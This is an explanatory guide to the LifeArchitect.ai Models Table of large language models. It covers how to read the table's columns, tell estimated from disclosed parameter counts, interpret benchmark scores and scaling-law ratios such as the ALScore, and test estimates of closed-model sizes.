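# The LifeArchitect.ai Models Table: how to read, check and cite its figures on large language models

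## What the Models Table is and how to read a row

The *Models Table* is a free public spreadsheet of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Alan D. Thompson maintains it by hand on his website, LifeArchitect.ai. Each row covers one model and gives its developer, its size, the amount of text it was trained on and its scores on four standard tests. The earliest entries are the first Transformer models, from 2017, and the latest are releases from June 2026. Most current language models descend from the Transformer design. Thompson uses "language model" loosely and includes models of proteins, robot movement and sleep recordings.

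OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their main models. Thompson enters his own estimates for these models in the same columns as figures that other labs have published, so anyone who takes a number from the table needs to know whether it is an estimate or a published figure.

Thompson also writes a newsletter, *The Memo*, and sells access to a larger version of the table through his firm, Life Architect Consulting. His site calls him "a world expert in artificial intelligence" and mentions a past leadership role in Mensa International, the high-IQ society. Thompson (2026) describes the table as the product of years of full-time work and says each model is added on the day it launches.

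The Models Table grew out of Thompson's charts of model sizes, which are collected with the spreadsheets behind them on his archive page, *Inside language models (2020–2026 archive)*. In March 2022 he added "What's in my AI?", a 26-page report on the datasets behind seven models, from OpenAI's GPT-1 to DeepMind's Gopher, and he still refers readers to it for his method of counting training text. He also ranked models by size in what he called a Billboard chart until December 2024, when he dropped it as "now redundant" because models had begun to reason at length before answering and a bigger model was no longer reliably better.

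The row numbers in the newest stored copy of the *Models Table*, from June 2026, reach 886. That figure, with its date, is better to quote than the round numbers, which come from different pages and different days. The page's heading has "700+" models in an earlier copy, with entries up to March 2026, and "800+" in the June copy. Thompson's profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, has "900+".

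### Parameters, tokens and experts

A language model is a very large mathematical function containing adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes these numbers in small steps until the model predicts the next piece of text well. Thompson counts parameters in billions (B), so 1,000B is a trillion (1T). The training text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words.

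A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of them. One example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in April 2026. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 61 layers, each with 384 "routed" experts (small sub-networks) and one shared expert. In each layer, the model uses the shared expert and six of the routed experts for each token. It has 1.6T parameters in total and uses about 49B of them, or 3%, for any one token.

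An MoE model therefore has two sizes. Total parameters are a guide to how much the model can store, and active parameters are a guide to how much computation it needs to run. The free table lists only the total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about four times as many total parameters as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, but uses only about an eighth as many on each token.

### One row, column by column

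Thompson defines 18 columns in a data dictionary on the table's page. The summary below applies them to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The parameter and token counts and the GPQA and HLE scores come from Thompson's methodology page. The ratio and the ALScore follow from his formulas, and the remaining details come from DeepSeek's documents.

| Column | What Thompson records | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Model; Lab | Name, and who trained or published it | DeepSeek-V4-Pro; DeepSeek-AI |
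| Parameters (B) | Total weights, for dense and MoE models alike | 1,600 |
| Tokens trained (B) | All tokens processed, start to finish | 33,000 |
| Ratio Tokens:Params | Tokens divided by parameters | 21:1 |
| ALScore | A rough power rating computed from parameters and tokens | 24.2 |
| MMLU; MMLU-Pro | Test scores, 0–100 | 90.1 (base model); 87.5 |
| GPQA; HLE | Test scores, 0–100 | 90.1; 37.7 |
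| Training dataset | A rough guide to the main datasets | No datasets named by the lab |
| Announced | Month and year; the table's sort order | April 2026 |
| Public? | Whether outsiders can use the model | Yes (green) |
| Arch | Dense or MoE | MoE |
| Tags | Reasoning model; state of the art at launch | Reasoning |
| Playground; Paper / Repo; Notes | Links and comments | Demo or weights; technical report |

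Several of these columns are easy to misread.

"Tokens trained" exceeds the size of the dataset whenever a model is trained on the same text more than once, because Thompson counts every pass. He also counts fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. The Notes column, which a third-party site called *LLM Timeline* has copied, shows some of his arithmetic. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, he adds about 15T tokens of continued training to the 15.5T used for the earlier Kimi K2 and gets 30.5T. For SleepFM, Stanford's model of sleep recordings, he multiplies about 12.6B tokens by ten passes. Each of those tokens is five seconds of sensor data, so the column does not always count text.

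The DeepSeek row does not quite meet Thompson's definition. DeepSeek gives 33T as the count for pre-training, the first and longest stage. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning came afterwards, so the start-to-finish figure must be somewhat higher. Someone comparing two rows should check whether both counts cover the same stages.

"Public?" shows whether people can access a model, not how it is licensed. Green means that they can download its weights, use it through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or try it on a demo page. Yellow means that the lab has shown only a video or a scripted demo, and red means that it never released the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a permissive MIT licence, is green because anyone can download it, but a proprietary model that runs only on its maker's servers also qualifies. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are all proprietary,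 but *LLM Timeline* labels them "License: open", apparently because the site's creator took "accessible" to mean "open".

The dataset column deserves the least weight. The whole entry in many recent rows is "synthetic, web-scale", meaning AI-generated text plus a large crawl of the web. Thompson often has little information to work from. DeepSeek (2026), for example, describes its pre-training data in the official V4 documentation only as public internet material and data licensed from third parties.

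### Italics for estimates, regular type for disclosed figures

Thompson puts a parameter or token figure in italics when it is his own estimate. Regular type means that the lab disclosed the number, that he took it from a paper, or that it is "otherwise on the public record". For example, Claude Opus 4.8's 5,000B belongs in italics because Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1,600B is public and belongs in regular type. An italic figure is the middle of a wide range. Thompson says "2T" covers anything from about 1T to 3T.

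The rule about italics is sensible but easy to miss, because Thompson explains it on the methodology page and not in the data dictionary, where most readers would look. The italics also disappear when someone exports the figures to a CSV file. In the plain-text list of models below the data dictionary, "5000B" for Claude Opus 4.8 has the same formatting as "1600B" for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Figures in regular type can also be imprecise. Thompson treats the 3T for xAI's Grok-3 as disclosed because the company's chief executive stated it publicly in November 2025, but that is a weaker source than a technical report that fully describes the architecture. Published numbers can differ slightly too. Thompson lists 685B for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, while DeepSeek's V4 report gives 671B for the V3.2 base model, a 2% difference that is harmless for most purposes.

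Revisions to the estimates can be much larger than that. The copy with entries up to March 2026 lists GPT-5 at 300B parameters, while the June copy lists it at 3,000B. OpenAI did not change the model's size in between, so a figure from the table means little without the date it was read.

### The free table and the paid one

Thompson says the free table has more than 10,000 data points and the paid edition, *Models Table Pro*, has more than 30,000. Pro's most useful addition is probably the column for active parameters. Pro also grades confidence separately for total parameters, active parameters and tokens, while the free table shows confidence only through italic or regular type. Other columns cover the licence, the context window (how much text a model can take in at once), the training hardware and the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Thompson uses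 the compute figure to calculate the time, cost, energy use and carbon emissions of a training run on three generations of Nvidia chips.

Pro is for institutions. One payment buys twelve months of access, the right to use the outputs commercially, and one 45-minute call with an expert. Customers may publish analysis based on the private columns but may not share the raw data, so outsiders have limited ways to check it.

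In its agreement with paying customers, dated 25 July 2026, Life Architect Consulting gives "no warranty as to accuracy" or as to suitability for investment and procurement decisions, and the customer takes on all the risk. Such disclaimers are standard for commercial data, but this one matters because so many of the figures that customers want most are estimates.

### The benchmark columns

The four tests differ mainly in difficulty. MMLU, from 2020, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro, from 2024, is a harder version with more answer options. GPQA, from 2023, has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that non-experts struggle with even when they can search the web. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), from January 2025, has very hard questions, some of which include images, from specialists in many fields.

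In December 2024 Thompson estimated that the highest practical score on both MMLU and GPQA was about 90%. Leading models have since exceeded that on GPQA, and their scores are now close together near the top of the scale. HLE scores still separate models, but they also depend more on test conditions than the scores in any other column.

The scores generally come from the labs. Thompson's GPQA and HLE figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro match DeepSeek's model card (the description published with the model) to the decimal, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, labels the same figures "vendor-reported". Labs choose which settings to report. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 90.1 on GPQA and 37.7 on HLE at maximum reasoning effort, but 72.9 and 7.7 with reasoning switched off.

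DeepSeek's MMLU score of 90.1 is for the base model, before fine-tuning, so it describes a different stage of the model from the GPQA score, which is also 90.1. Thompson also sometimes enters a score from a related test instead. According to his notes, the MMLU entry for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a score on Global MMLU, a multilingual version, and the one for GPT-5.2 is for Spanish.

The HLE column is the most misleading because it mixes scores achieved with and without tools. Some labs let the model search the web and run code during the exam, some do not, and many report both results. A score with tools measures both what a model knows and how well it can look things up and calculate. Thompson lists 54 for Kimi K2.6 and 37.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an apparent lead of 16 points. Moonshot's model card, on Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* page, shows that Kimi scored 54 with search, a code interpreter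 and web browsing, and 34.7 without tools. DeepSeek's 37.7 is a score without tools, and its model reached 48.2 with them.

| HLE score | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| As Thompson lists it | 54 | 37.7 |
| Without tools | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| With tools | 54.0 | 48.2 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3 points ahead when neither model uses tools, and Kimi K2.6 is about 6 points ahead when both do, so neither comparison supports the 16-point lead. The 3-point lead is also uncertain, because DeepSeek's own comparison lists Kimi's score without tools as 36.4, which is Moonshot's result on the text-only questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cannot read images, and if its score also covers only the text questions, its lead shrinks to 1.3 points.

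Thompson sometimes records the condition in the Notes column. He notes that MiniMax-M2.5's score is without tools and Claude Opus 4.8's is with tools. But the HLE column contains both kinds of score, so sorting by it mixes them. The only safe way to compare models is to check the lab's model card for each row.

### The score converter

Thompson also offers a calculator that turns a score on one test into a rough score on another. Its formula for HLE is

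HLE = (GPQA − 35) ÷ 5.

The formula works well for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. It gives 3.7 from a GPQA score of 53.6, and Thompson lists 3.1. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it gives 11.0, but Thompson lists 37.7. DeepSeek's results at different effort settings suggest where the formula fails.

| Model and setting | GPQA | HLE by the formula | HLE reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
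| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 72.9 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high effort | 89.1 | 10.8 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum effort | 90.1 | 11.0 | 37.7 |

For a model released two years after GPT-4o, the formula's estimate is almost exactly right with reasoning off, but only a third of the actual score with reasoning on. The model's age seems to matter much less than whether it reasons. Adjusting the GPQA score entered into the formula can't correct the estimate, because even a perfect 100 converts to an HLE score of only 13.

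That limit helps show whether Thompson ever enters converted scores in the table. Any HLE figure above 13 must have come from a source other than the converter. Some rows from June 2026, such as those for VibeThinker-3B and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, have a GPQA score but an empty HLE cell, which the converter could easily have filled. Both facts suggest that he does not enter converted scores. But Thompson does not address the question in his data dictionary or on his methodology page, and his italics rule covers only parameters and tokens, so a converted score would not be marked. A low HLE score, especially for an older model, could therefore be a conversion unless it appears in the lab's own publication.

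## Calculating the tokens-to-parameters ratio, the ALScore and training compute

Thompson calculates two columns, the tokens-to-parameters ratio and the ALScore, from the parameter and token counts in the same row. Readers can use the same two counts to calculate training compute, which is not in the free table. An error in either count affects all three results.

The tokens-to-parameters ratio is the number of training tokens divided by the number of parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175B parameters, on 300B tokens, which gives 300 ÷ 175, or 1.7:1. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70B model from 2022, on 1,400B tokens, which gives 20:1. Thompson rounds up to a whole number, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 20.6 becomes 21:1.

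### Where 20:1 comes from

The usual formula for training compute is

compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the 6 in the formula. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For Gopher, DeepMind's 280B model trained on 300B tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eighth below DeepMind's own count of 5.76 × 10^23.

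With a fixed compute budget, a lab that doubles a model's size must halve its training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split. They trained more than 400 models, with 70M to 16B parameters, on 5B to 500B tokens, and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They analysed the results in three ways:

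- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They set nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each one.
- They fitted an equation to all the results: loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became.

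They concluded from all three methods that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, which keeps the best ratio roughly constant. Their projections run from 8B tokens for a 400M-parameter model to 216.2T tokens for a 10T-parameter model, so the ratio stays close to 20:1 across a 25,000-fold range of sizes.

DeepMind then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530B parameters.

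The fitted equation turned out to be the weak part of the study. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, a replication by the research group Epoch AI, recovered much of the data from DeepMind's published charts and found that the equation fitted it poorly. The stated uncertainty was also implausibly small, since such precision would have taken hundreds of thousands of training runs. Each version of the equation implies a best model for Gopher's budget:

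| Source of the estimate | Parameters | Tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, first method | 67B | 1.5T | 22:1 |
| Hoffmann, second method | 63B | 1.4T | 22:1 |
| Hoffmann, equation as published | 40B | 2.4T | 59:1 |
| Epoch AI's corrected equation | 72B | 1.3T | 18:1 |

The correction brings the equation back into agreement with the other two methods. Thompson quotes another figure from Epoch AI's paper, 25.6:1, and lists it as 26:1. The corrected equation gives 18:1 at Gopher's budget and slightly more at smaller ones, so "about 20:1" is as precise as the evidence allows.

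### Thompson's list of scaling laws

On his page about Chinchilla scaling, Thompson (2023) lists eight ratios as "scaling laws". They answer different questions.

| Thompson's label | Ratio | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 1.7:1 | How OpenAI trained GPT-3 |
| Chinchilla | 20:1 | Best use of training compute |
| Mosaic | 190:1 | One example of the best split when the cost of running the model also counts |
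| DeepSeek | 30:1 | Centre of a range that depends on data quality |
| University of Warsaw | 8:1 | Best use of training compute for a very large MoE model, per active parameter |
| Tsinghua | 192:1 | Best use of training compute with a newer training set-up |
| Epoch AI | 26:1 | Re-analysis of the Chinchilla data |
| Llama 3 | 1,875:1 | How Meta trained its 8B model |

The 1.7:1 attributed to Kaplan is GPT-3's 300B tokens divided by its 175B parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.73 and the best number of tokens with compute to the power 0.27, so the ratio they recommend depends on the compute budget. With ten times the compute, a lab following this advice would build a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens, which would lower the ratio by two-thirds. At GPT-3's level of compute, their formulas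 give about 0.35:1. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes 1.7:1 as close to Kaplan's recommendation, which is fair as a rough comparison.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explain most of Kaplan's disagreement with Hoffmann. Kaplan's team studied models of up to 1.5B parameters and left out embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a very small model. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and found that the exponent for model size was 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without them, so the same models reproduced both teams' results. This is a good reason to prefer Hoffmann's answer.

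Llama 3's ratio of 1,875:1 (15T tokens ÷ 8B parameters) is also one lab's choice. Thompson supports it with a comment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the model was still improving at that point and that current models were "undertrained" by a factor of 100 to 1,000. But a model can keep improving long after extra training stops being the best use of compute. Both Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams concluded that labs with a fixed compute budget should stop training well before a model stops improving.

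Thompson also wrongly writes on the page that, for a fixed compute budget, Chinchilla showed a need for 11 times more data than GPT-3 used. Training a 175B model on that much data would take 11 times the compute. With GPT-3's actual budget, the 20:1 rule gives a model of about 51B parameters trained on 1.0T tokens, which is 3.4 times the data GPT-3 used.

### Why labs train far past 20:1

Hoffmann's optimum accounts only for training compute. Each token a model later processes for a user takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model uses less compute throughout its time in service. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models with ratios far above 20:1 as deliberately overtrained for this reason.

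Thompson illustrates the trade-off with an example from researchers at the AI company MosaicML. It compares a 70B model trained on 4.26T tokens with a 41.6B model trained on 7.92T. Hoffmann's published equation predicts the same loss for both. The smaller model takes about 10% more compute to train but 41% less to run, so it makes up for the extra training compute after processing about 3.3T tokens. Thompson estimated in December 2022 that ChatGPT was producing 45B words a day, or about 60B tokens. At that rate, the smaller model would reach that point in about eight weeks.

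The exact ratio of 190:1 is less certain than the reasoning behind it. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the MosaicML team relied on the badly fitted equation. With the corrected equation, the smaller model comes out very slightly worse than the larger one.

Very small models have the highest ratios. Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on 36T tokens, a ratio of 60,000:1. When the model came out in April 2025, that was the highest ratio for a text model in Thompson's table. Liquid AI passed it in April 2026 with LFM2.5-350M, which was trained on 28T tokens and has a ratio of 80,000:1.

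By the standard formula, training LFM2.5-350M took 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of Chinchilla's compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a 22B model on about 440B tokens. Epoch AI's equation predicts a loss of 2.05 for the 22B model and 2.36 for LFM2.5-350M, although 28T tokens is far beyond the range of the data used to fit the equation. The 22B model would also need 63 times as much compute to run, and far more memory. A high ratio therefore suggests that the lab wanted a small model that is cheap to run, and is a poor guide to the model's capability.

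### The ALScore restates compute

Thompson calls the ALScore a "quick and dirty" rating of a model's power in *Inside language models (2020–2026 archive)*. The formula, with both counts in billions, is

ALScore = √(parameters × tokens) ÷ 300.

In mid-2023 he counted any model with a score of 1.0 or more as powerful. The table below applies the formula to four dense models.

| Model | Parameters (B) | Tokens (B) | ALScore | Compute (FLOP) |
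|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 0.76 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 1.04 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 1.26 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 0.35 | 28,000 | 0.33 | 5.9 × 10^22 |

For a dense model, the ALScore contains the same information as training compute, because both depend only on parameters × tokens. Squaring the score and adjusting for the units gives

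compute ≈ 5.4 × 10^23 × ALScore².

The square matters when comparing models, because a model with twice the ALScore took four times the compute.

The ALScore does not reflect how a lab divided its compute between parameters and tokens, which Hoffmann's team showed to be important. Megatron-Turing NLG has a higher ALScore than Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla did better on nearly every test given to both models. The score also does not reflect better data or training methods, so it is a poor way to compare models from different years.

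It also misses most of the benefit of reasoning. For that reason, Thompson replaced his size-based ranking in December 2024 with a list of the top models by MMLU and GPQA scores, but he kept the ALScore column. More recent evidence supports dropping the ranking. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's models in December 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, but each comparison is between models from the same company.

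### Mixture-of-experts models break the columns

The 6 in the compute formula comes from operations that each parameter performs on each token, so for an MoE model the formula needs the active count, not the total that Thompson's free table lists. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the choice changes every result:

| Parameter count used | Ratio | ALScore | 6 × parameters × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total: 1,600B | 21:1 | 24.2 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
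| Active: 49B | 673:1 | 4.2 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The compute figure based on active parameters is correct, and the one based on total parameters is 33 times too high. DeepSeek used about 16 times as much compute to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro as DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The models' ALScores in the table, 24.2 and 1.04 respectively, would suggest a multiple of about 540.

The 21:1 ratio also misleads by making DeepSeek-V4-Pro look like a textbook case of Chinchilla scaling. Hoffmann's team derived the 20:1 rule from dense models, and there is no agreed equivalent for MoE models. The University of Warsaw study on Thompson's list found that the optimum fell from 44 to 8 tokens per active parameter as models grew. Replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov guesses about 60, half his earlier figure, for a model that uses an eighth of its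 parameters at a time. DeepSeek's ratio of 673 tokens per active parameter is far above all of these, so the lab probably also wanted a model that was cheap to run. Thompson seems aware of the problem, since he labels the ratio chart that accompanies the *Models Table* "Dense models only", but the table's ratio column still includes MoE models.

Thompson also offers a formula for the size of a dense model with roughly the same ability as an MoE model:

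dense equivalent = √(total parameters × active parameters).

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the geometric mean of total and active parameters is √(1,600 × 49) = 280B. Using a figure between the two is reasonable, because an MoE model should be more capable than a dense model the size of its active part and less capable than one the size of its total. But any average would fall between them, and Thompson gives no experiment to support this one. Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier work that found adding experts helped less as models grew, which a single formula for all sizes can't capture. The 280B figure is at best a rough guide to ability, and it doesn't belong in the compute formula.

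### A check on Claude

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the article with the Sonnet figures, responds to an OpenAI proposal for shared limits on AI development. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's statement that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later clarified that this figure includes training after pre-training.

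Thompson's estimate for recent Claude Opus models is 5,000B parameters. The compute formula shows how many tokens a model of that size could process before reaching 10^26 FLOP:

| Parameters used per token | Tokens at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 5,000B (a dense model) | 3.3T |
| 450B (Nesov's guess for Opus 4.x) | 37T |
| 200B (a hypothetical figure) | 83T |

A dense model with 5,000B parameters would reach the limit at 0.67 tokens per parameter, well below GPT-3's ratio. Such a low ratio is not believable for a leading model in 2026, when Liquid AI trained a model with 350M parameters on 28T tokens. Multiplying 5,000B by a realistic number of tokens therefore gives a compute figure too high for any model Kaplan's statement covers.

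The statement covers "most" models and does not name them. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below the limit and that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, are above it. Even for a model below the limit, the disclosure does not refute Thompson's 5,000B, because the limit constrains active parameters and tokens, and an MoE model can have any number of other parameters that it doesn't use for a given token.

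## How undisclosed sizes are estimated, and how to test an estimate

Thompson estimates the size of a closed model by combining five kinds of evidence: its price, its benchmark scores, the hardware and demand behind it, comparison with open models, and what insiders tell him or the press. On his methodology page, he works through the estimates for only one family of models, xAI's Grok. He explains his estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Mythos more fully in separate papers and paid editions of his newsletter.

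He gives a range of about 1T to 3T for an entry of "2T". With the factor-of-two margin that Epoch AI uses, the range would be 1T to 4T. Even that margin has been too narrow at least once. GPT-5's old entry of 300B would have had a range of 150B to 600B, but its current entry is 3,000B.

### The five kinds of evidence

Prices are public and easy to check. They are some evidence of a model's active parameter count, which largely determines what it costs to run, but labs' profit margins vary and outsiders can't see them. Even a reliable active count wouldn't narrow down the total much. Among the open models on Thompson's page, the active share ranges from 3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 17% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so a model with 50B active parameters could have anywhere from about 290B to 1.6T in total. Thompson says he treats price as one input among many.

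Public benchmark scores also give evidence of a model's size, but it is weak. Thompson reasons that a big jump between generations has usually come with more parameters and more training compute. Li (2026) found in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that size explained only 52% of the variation in GPQA scores across 30 open models. Among models of the same size, scores rose by about 2 points a month, so a gain of 24 points in a year may involve no increase in size.

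Hardware and demand limit how large a model can be. A lab can't use more training compute than its chips supply, and a model with many users can't be too expensive to serve. Outsiders can check announcements about data centres and user numbers, but they rarely know how many chips a lab used for one training run or for how long. Even a known compute ceiling, such as Anthropic's 10^26 FLOP, doesn't determine the total size of an MoE model.

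Open models have known sizes to compare against, and this is the easiest evidence to verify. However, size and ability are only loosely related. On Thompson's list, gpt-oss-20b scores 71.5 on GPQA with 21B parameters, gpt-oss-120b scores 80.1 with 117B, and Kimi K2.6 scores 90.5 with 1T. The list also includes GPT-4o at 200B, but that size is Thompson's own estimate, so it can't be used to check his other estimates.

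Private information is the hardest evidence to judge. Thompson says that contacts at several labs give him context he can't publish, and that it "in some cases directly shapes specific entries". Those entries could be the most accurate in the table, but he doesn't identify them. He also weighs rumours, executives' remarks and news reports. Readers can check these only where he names the source.

### Token estimates depend on size estimates

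Thompson estimates a model's token count by multiplying his parameter estimate by an assumed tokens-to-parameters ratio, then adjusting the result using whatever the lab has said about compute, training time, hardware and data. When the lab has said little, the token count is mostly the parameter estimate multiplied by that ratio.

Errors then compound. If P is the parameter count and r the assumed ratio, the token count is r × P, and for a dense model

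compute ≈ 6 × r × P².

At 20 tokens per parameter, the low end of "2T" is 1T parameters and 20T tokens, which gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The high end is 3T parameters and 60T tokens, which gives 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. A threefold range in size therefore produces a ninefold range in compute, but only a threefold range in ALScore.

The ratio in such a row is partly an input to the estimate, so it is weak evidence of how the lab trained the model. A study of how labs choose their ratios would be more reliable without the rows in italics.

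### The Grok estimates

Thompson's best evidence for his method is his estimate of Grok's size. By July 2025, he had listed Grok-3 and Grok-4 at about 3T parameters each. On 15 November 2025, xAI's chief executive said publicly that both models used a 3T base and that Grok-5 would have 6T. Thompson says he based his estimate mainly on xAI's disclosures about its Colossus data centre, and also on price and comparison with open models.

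Thompson counts two matches, but Grok-3 and Grok-4 share a base, so this is one correct estimate. xAI had already said that Grok-4 came from further training of an existing model, so anyone with the right size for Grok-3 would also have had the right size for Grok-4. Thompson also chose the example, and his page has no list of estimates that turned out wrong. Since private contacts influence some entries, an outsider can't tell which kind of evidence produced the match.

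Thompson's other external check is for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He quotes Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who also arrived at about 200B and said the figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The two estimates agree, but neither can be confirmed because o1's size is undisclosed.

### Testing sizes with obscure facts

Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, has a more independent test, which estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model can't use reasoning to work out when a small museum opened, so it has to store the date. Earlier experiments suggest that models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

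Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and a very hard one asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). He gave them to open models of known size, 89 in the original version of April 2026 and 93 in a later revision, and fitted a line to the results. In the revision the line is

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242.

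He estimates a closed model's size by putting its score into the equation and solving for the parameter count. GPT-4.1 answered 77.2% correctly, which gives 10^3.33, or about 2,150B parameters. The line uses total parameters, which predicted recall better than active parameters did, so the results are comparable with the table's size column.

The method is coarse because a tenfold increase in parameters adds only 16 percentage points of accuracy. An error of 5 points therefore doubles or halves the estimated size. Li's 90% ranges run from about a third of the estimate to three times it. When he left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size. Only one of the models he used to fit the line, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has well over 1T parameters, so estimates for the largest closed models go beyond his data.

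The April version also had serious errors. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code didn't match the paper. Li deducted marks for wrong answers, but his code raised any negative tier score to zero. This helped small models that guess a lot, which flattened the line and inflated the estimates for large models. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had an incorrect answer key. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7T to about 1.5T. Sturb and LawrenceC don't trust 1.5T either, and took the drop as a sign that the estimates are unstable.

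Li accepted the criticism. He replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, and that for now the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". In the revision he stopped deducting marks and removed 89 flawed questions, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 was 4.7T parameters.

Thompson reprints the April figures on his page, last updated in June 2026, and picks out four models (the first four rows below) on which the two methods roughly agree. Li gives no revised ranges for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Opus 4, so the ranges here are calculated from his accuracy scores and equation.

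| Model | *Models Table* | Li's 90% range, April | Li's 90% range, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5T | 1.8–15.6T | 0.5–5.1T |
| GPT-5 | 3T | 1.4–12.1T | 0.6–6.3T |
| Grok-4 | 3T (disclosed) | 1.1–9.4T | 0.6–6.3T |
| Grok-3 | 3T (disclosed) | 0.7–6.3T | 0.6–6.6T |
| GPT-5.5 | 3T | 3.2–28.7T (outside) | 1.5–15.1T |
| GPT-4o | 0.2T | 0.24–2.1T (outside) | 0.12–1.2T |
| o3 | 0.6T | 1.0–8.9T (outside) | 0.65–6.7T (outside) |
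| GPT-4.1 | 0.3T | 0.72–6.4T (outside) | 0.68–6.9T (outside) |
| o1 | 0.2T | 1.2–10.3T (outside) | 0.4–4.1T (outside) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6T | 0.48–4.2T (outside) | 0.07–0.67T (outside) |

The four agreements are weaker support than they look. The Grok rows compare Li's estimates with a disclosed size, so they test Li's method and not Thompson's. The GPT-5 figures agree only because Thompson raised his, possibly after reading Li's paper. His earlier figure, 300B, is outside both of Li's ranges. The remaining agreement is for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 5T estimate only just fits the revised range.

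Some disagreements don't count against Thompson. Claude Opus 4 often declines to answer obscure questions, and Li scores a refusal as a fact the model doesn't know, so he treats his estimates for such models as lower bounds. A lower bound can't show that 6T is too high. The figure for o3 is only 50B outside the revised range.

The discrepancies for GPT-4.1 and o1 are harder to dismiss. Thompson lists GPT-4.1 at 300B, but the low end of Li's range stayed above 400B under each of the five penalties Li tried for wrong answers. Thompson lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 400B, which is also below its revised range of 0.9T to 9.6T. Thompson's figures for all three models are probably too low.

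### Thompson's reply

Thompson answers that Li measures knowledge capacity, which isn't the same as parameter count. A closed model trained on denser data might store more facts per parameter than the open models Li used for comparison, which would make Li's estimate of its size too high.

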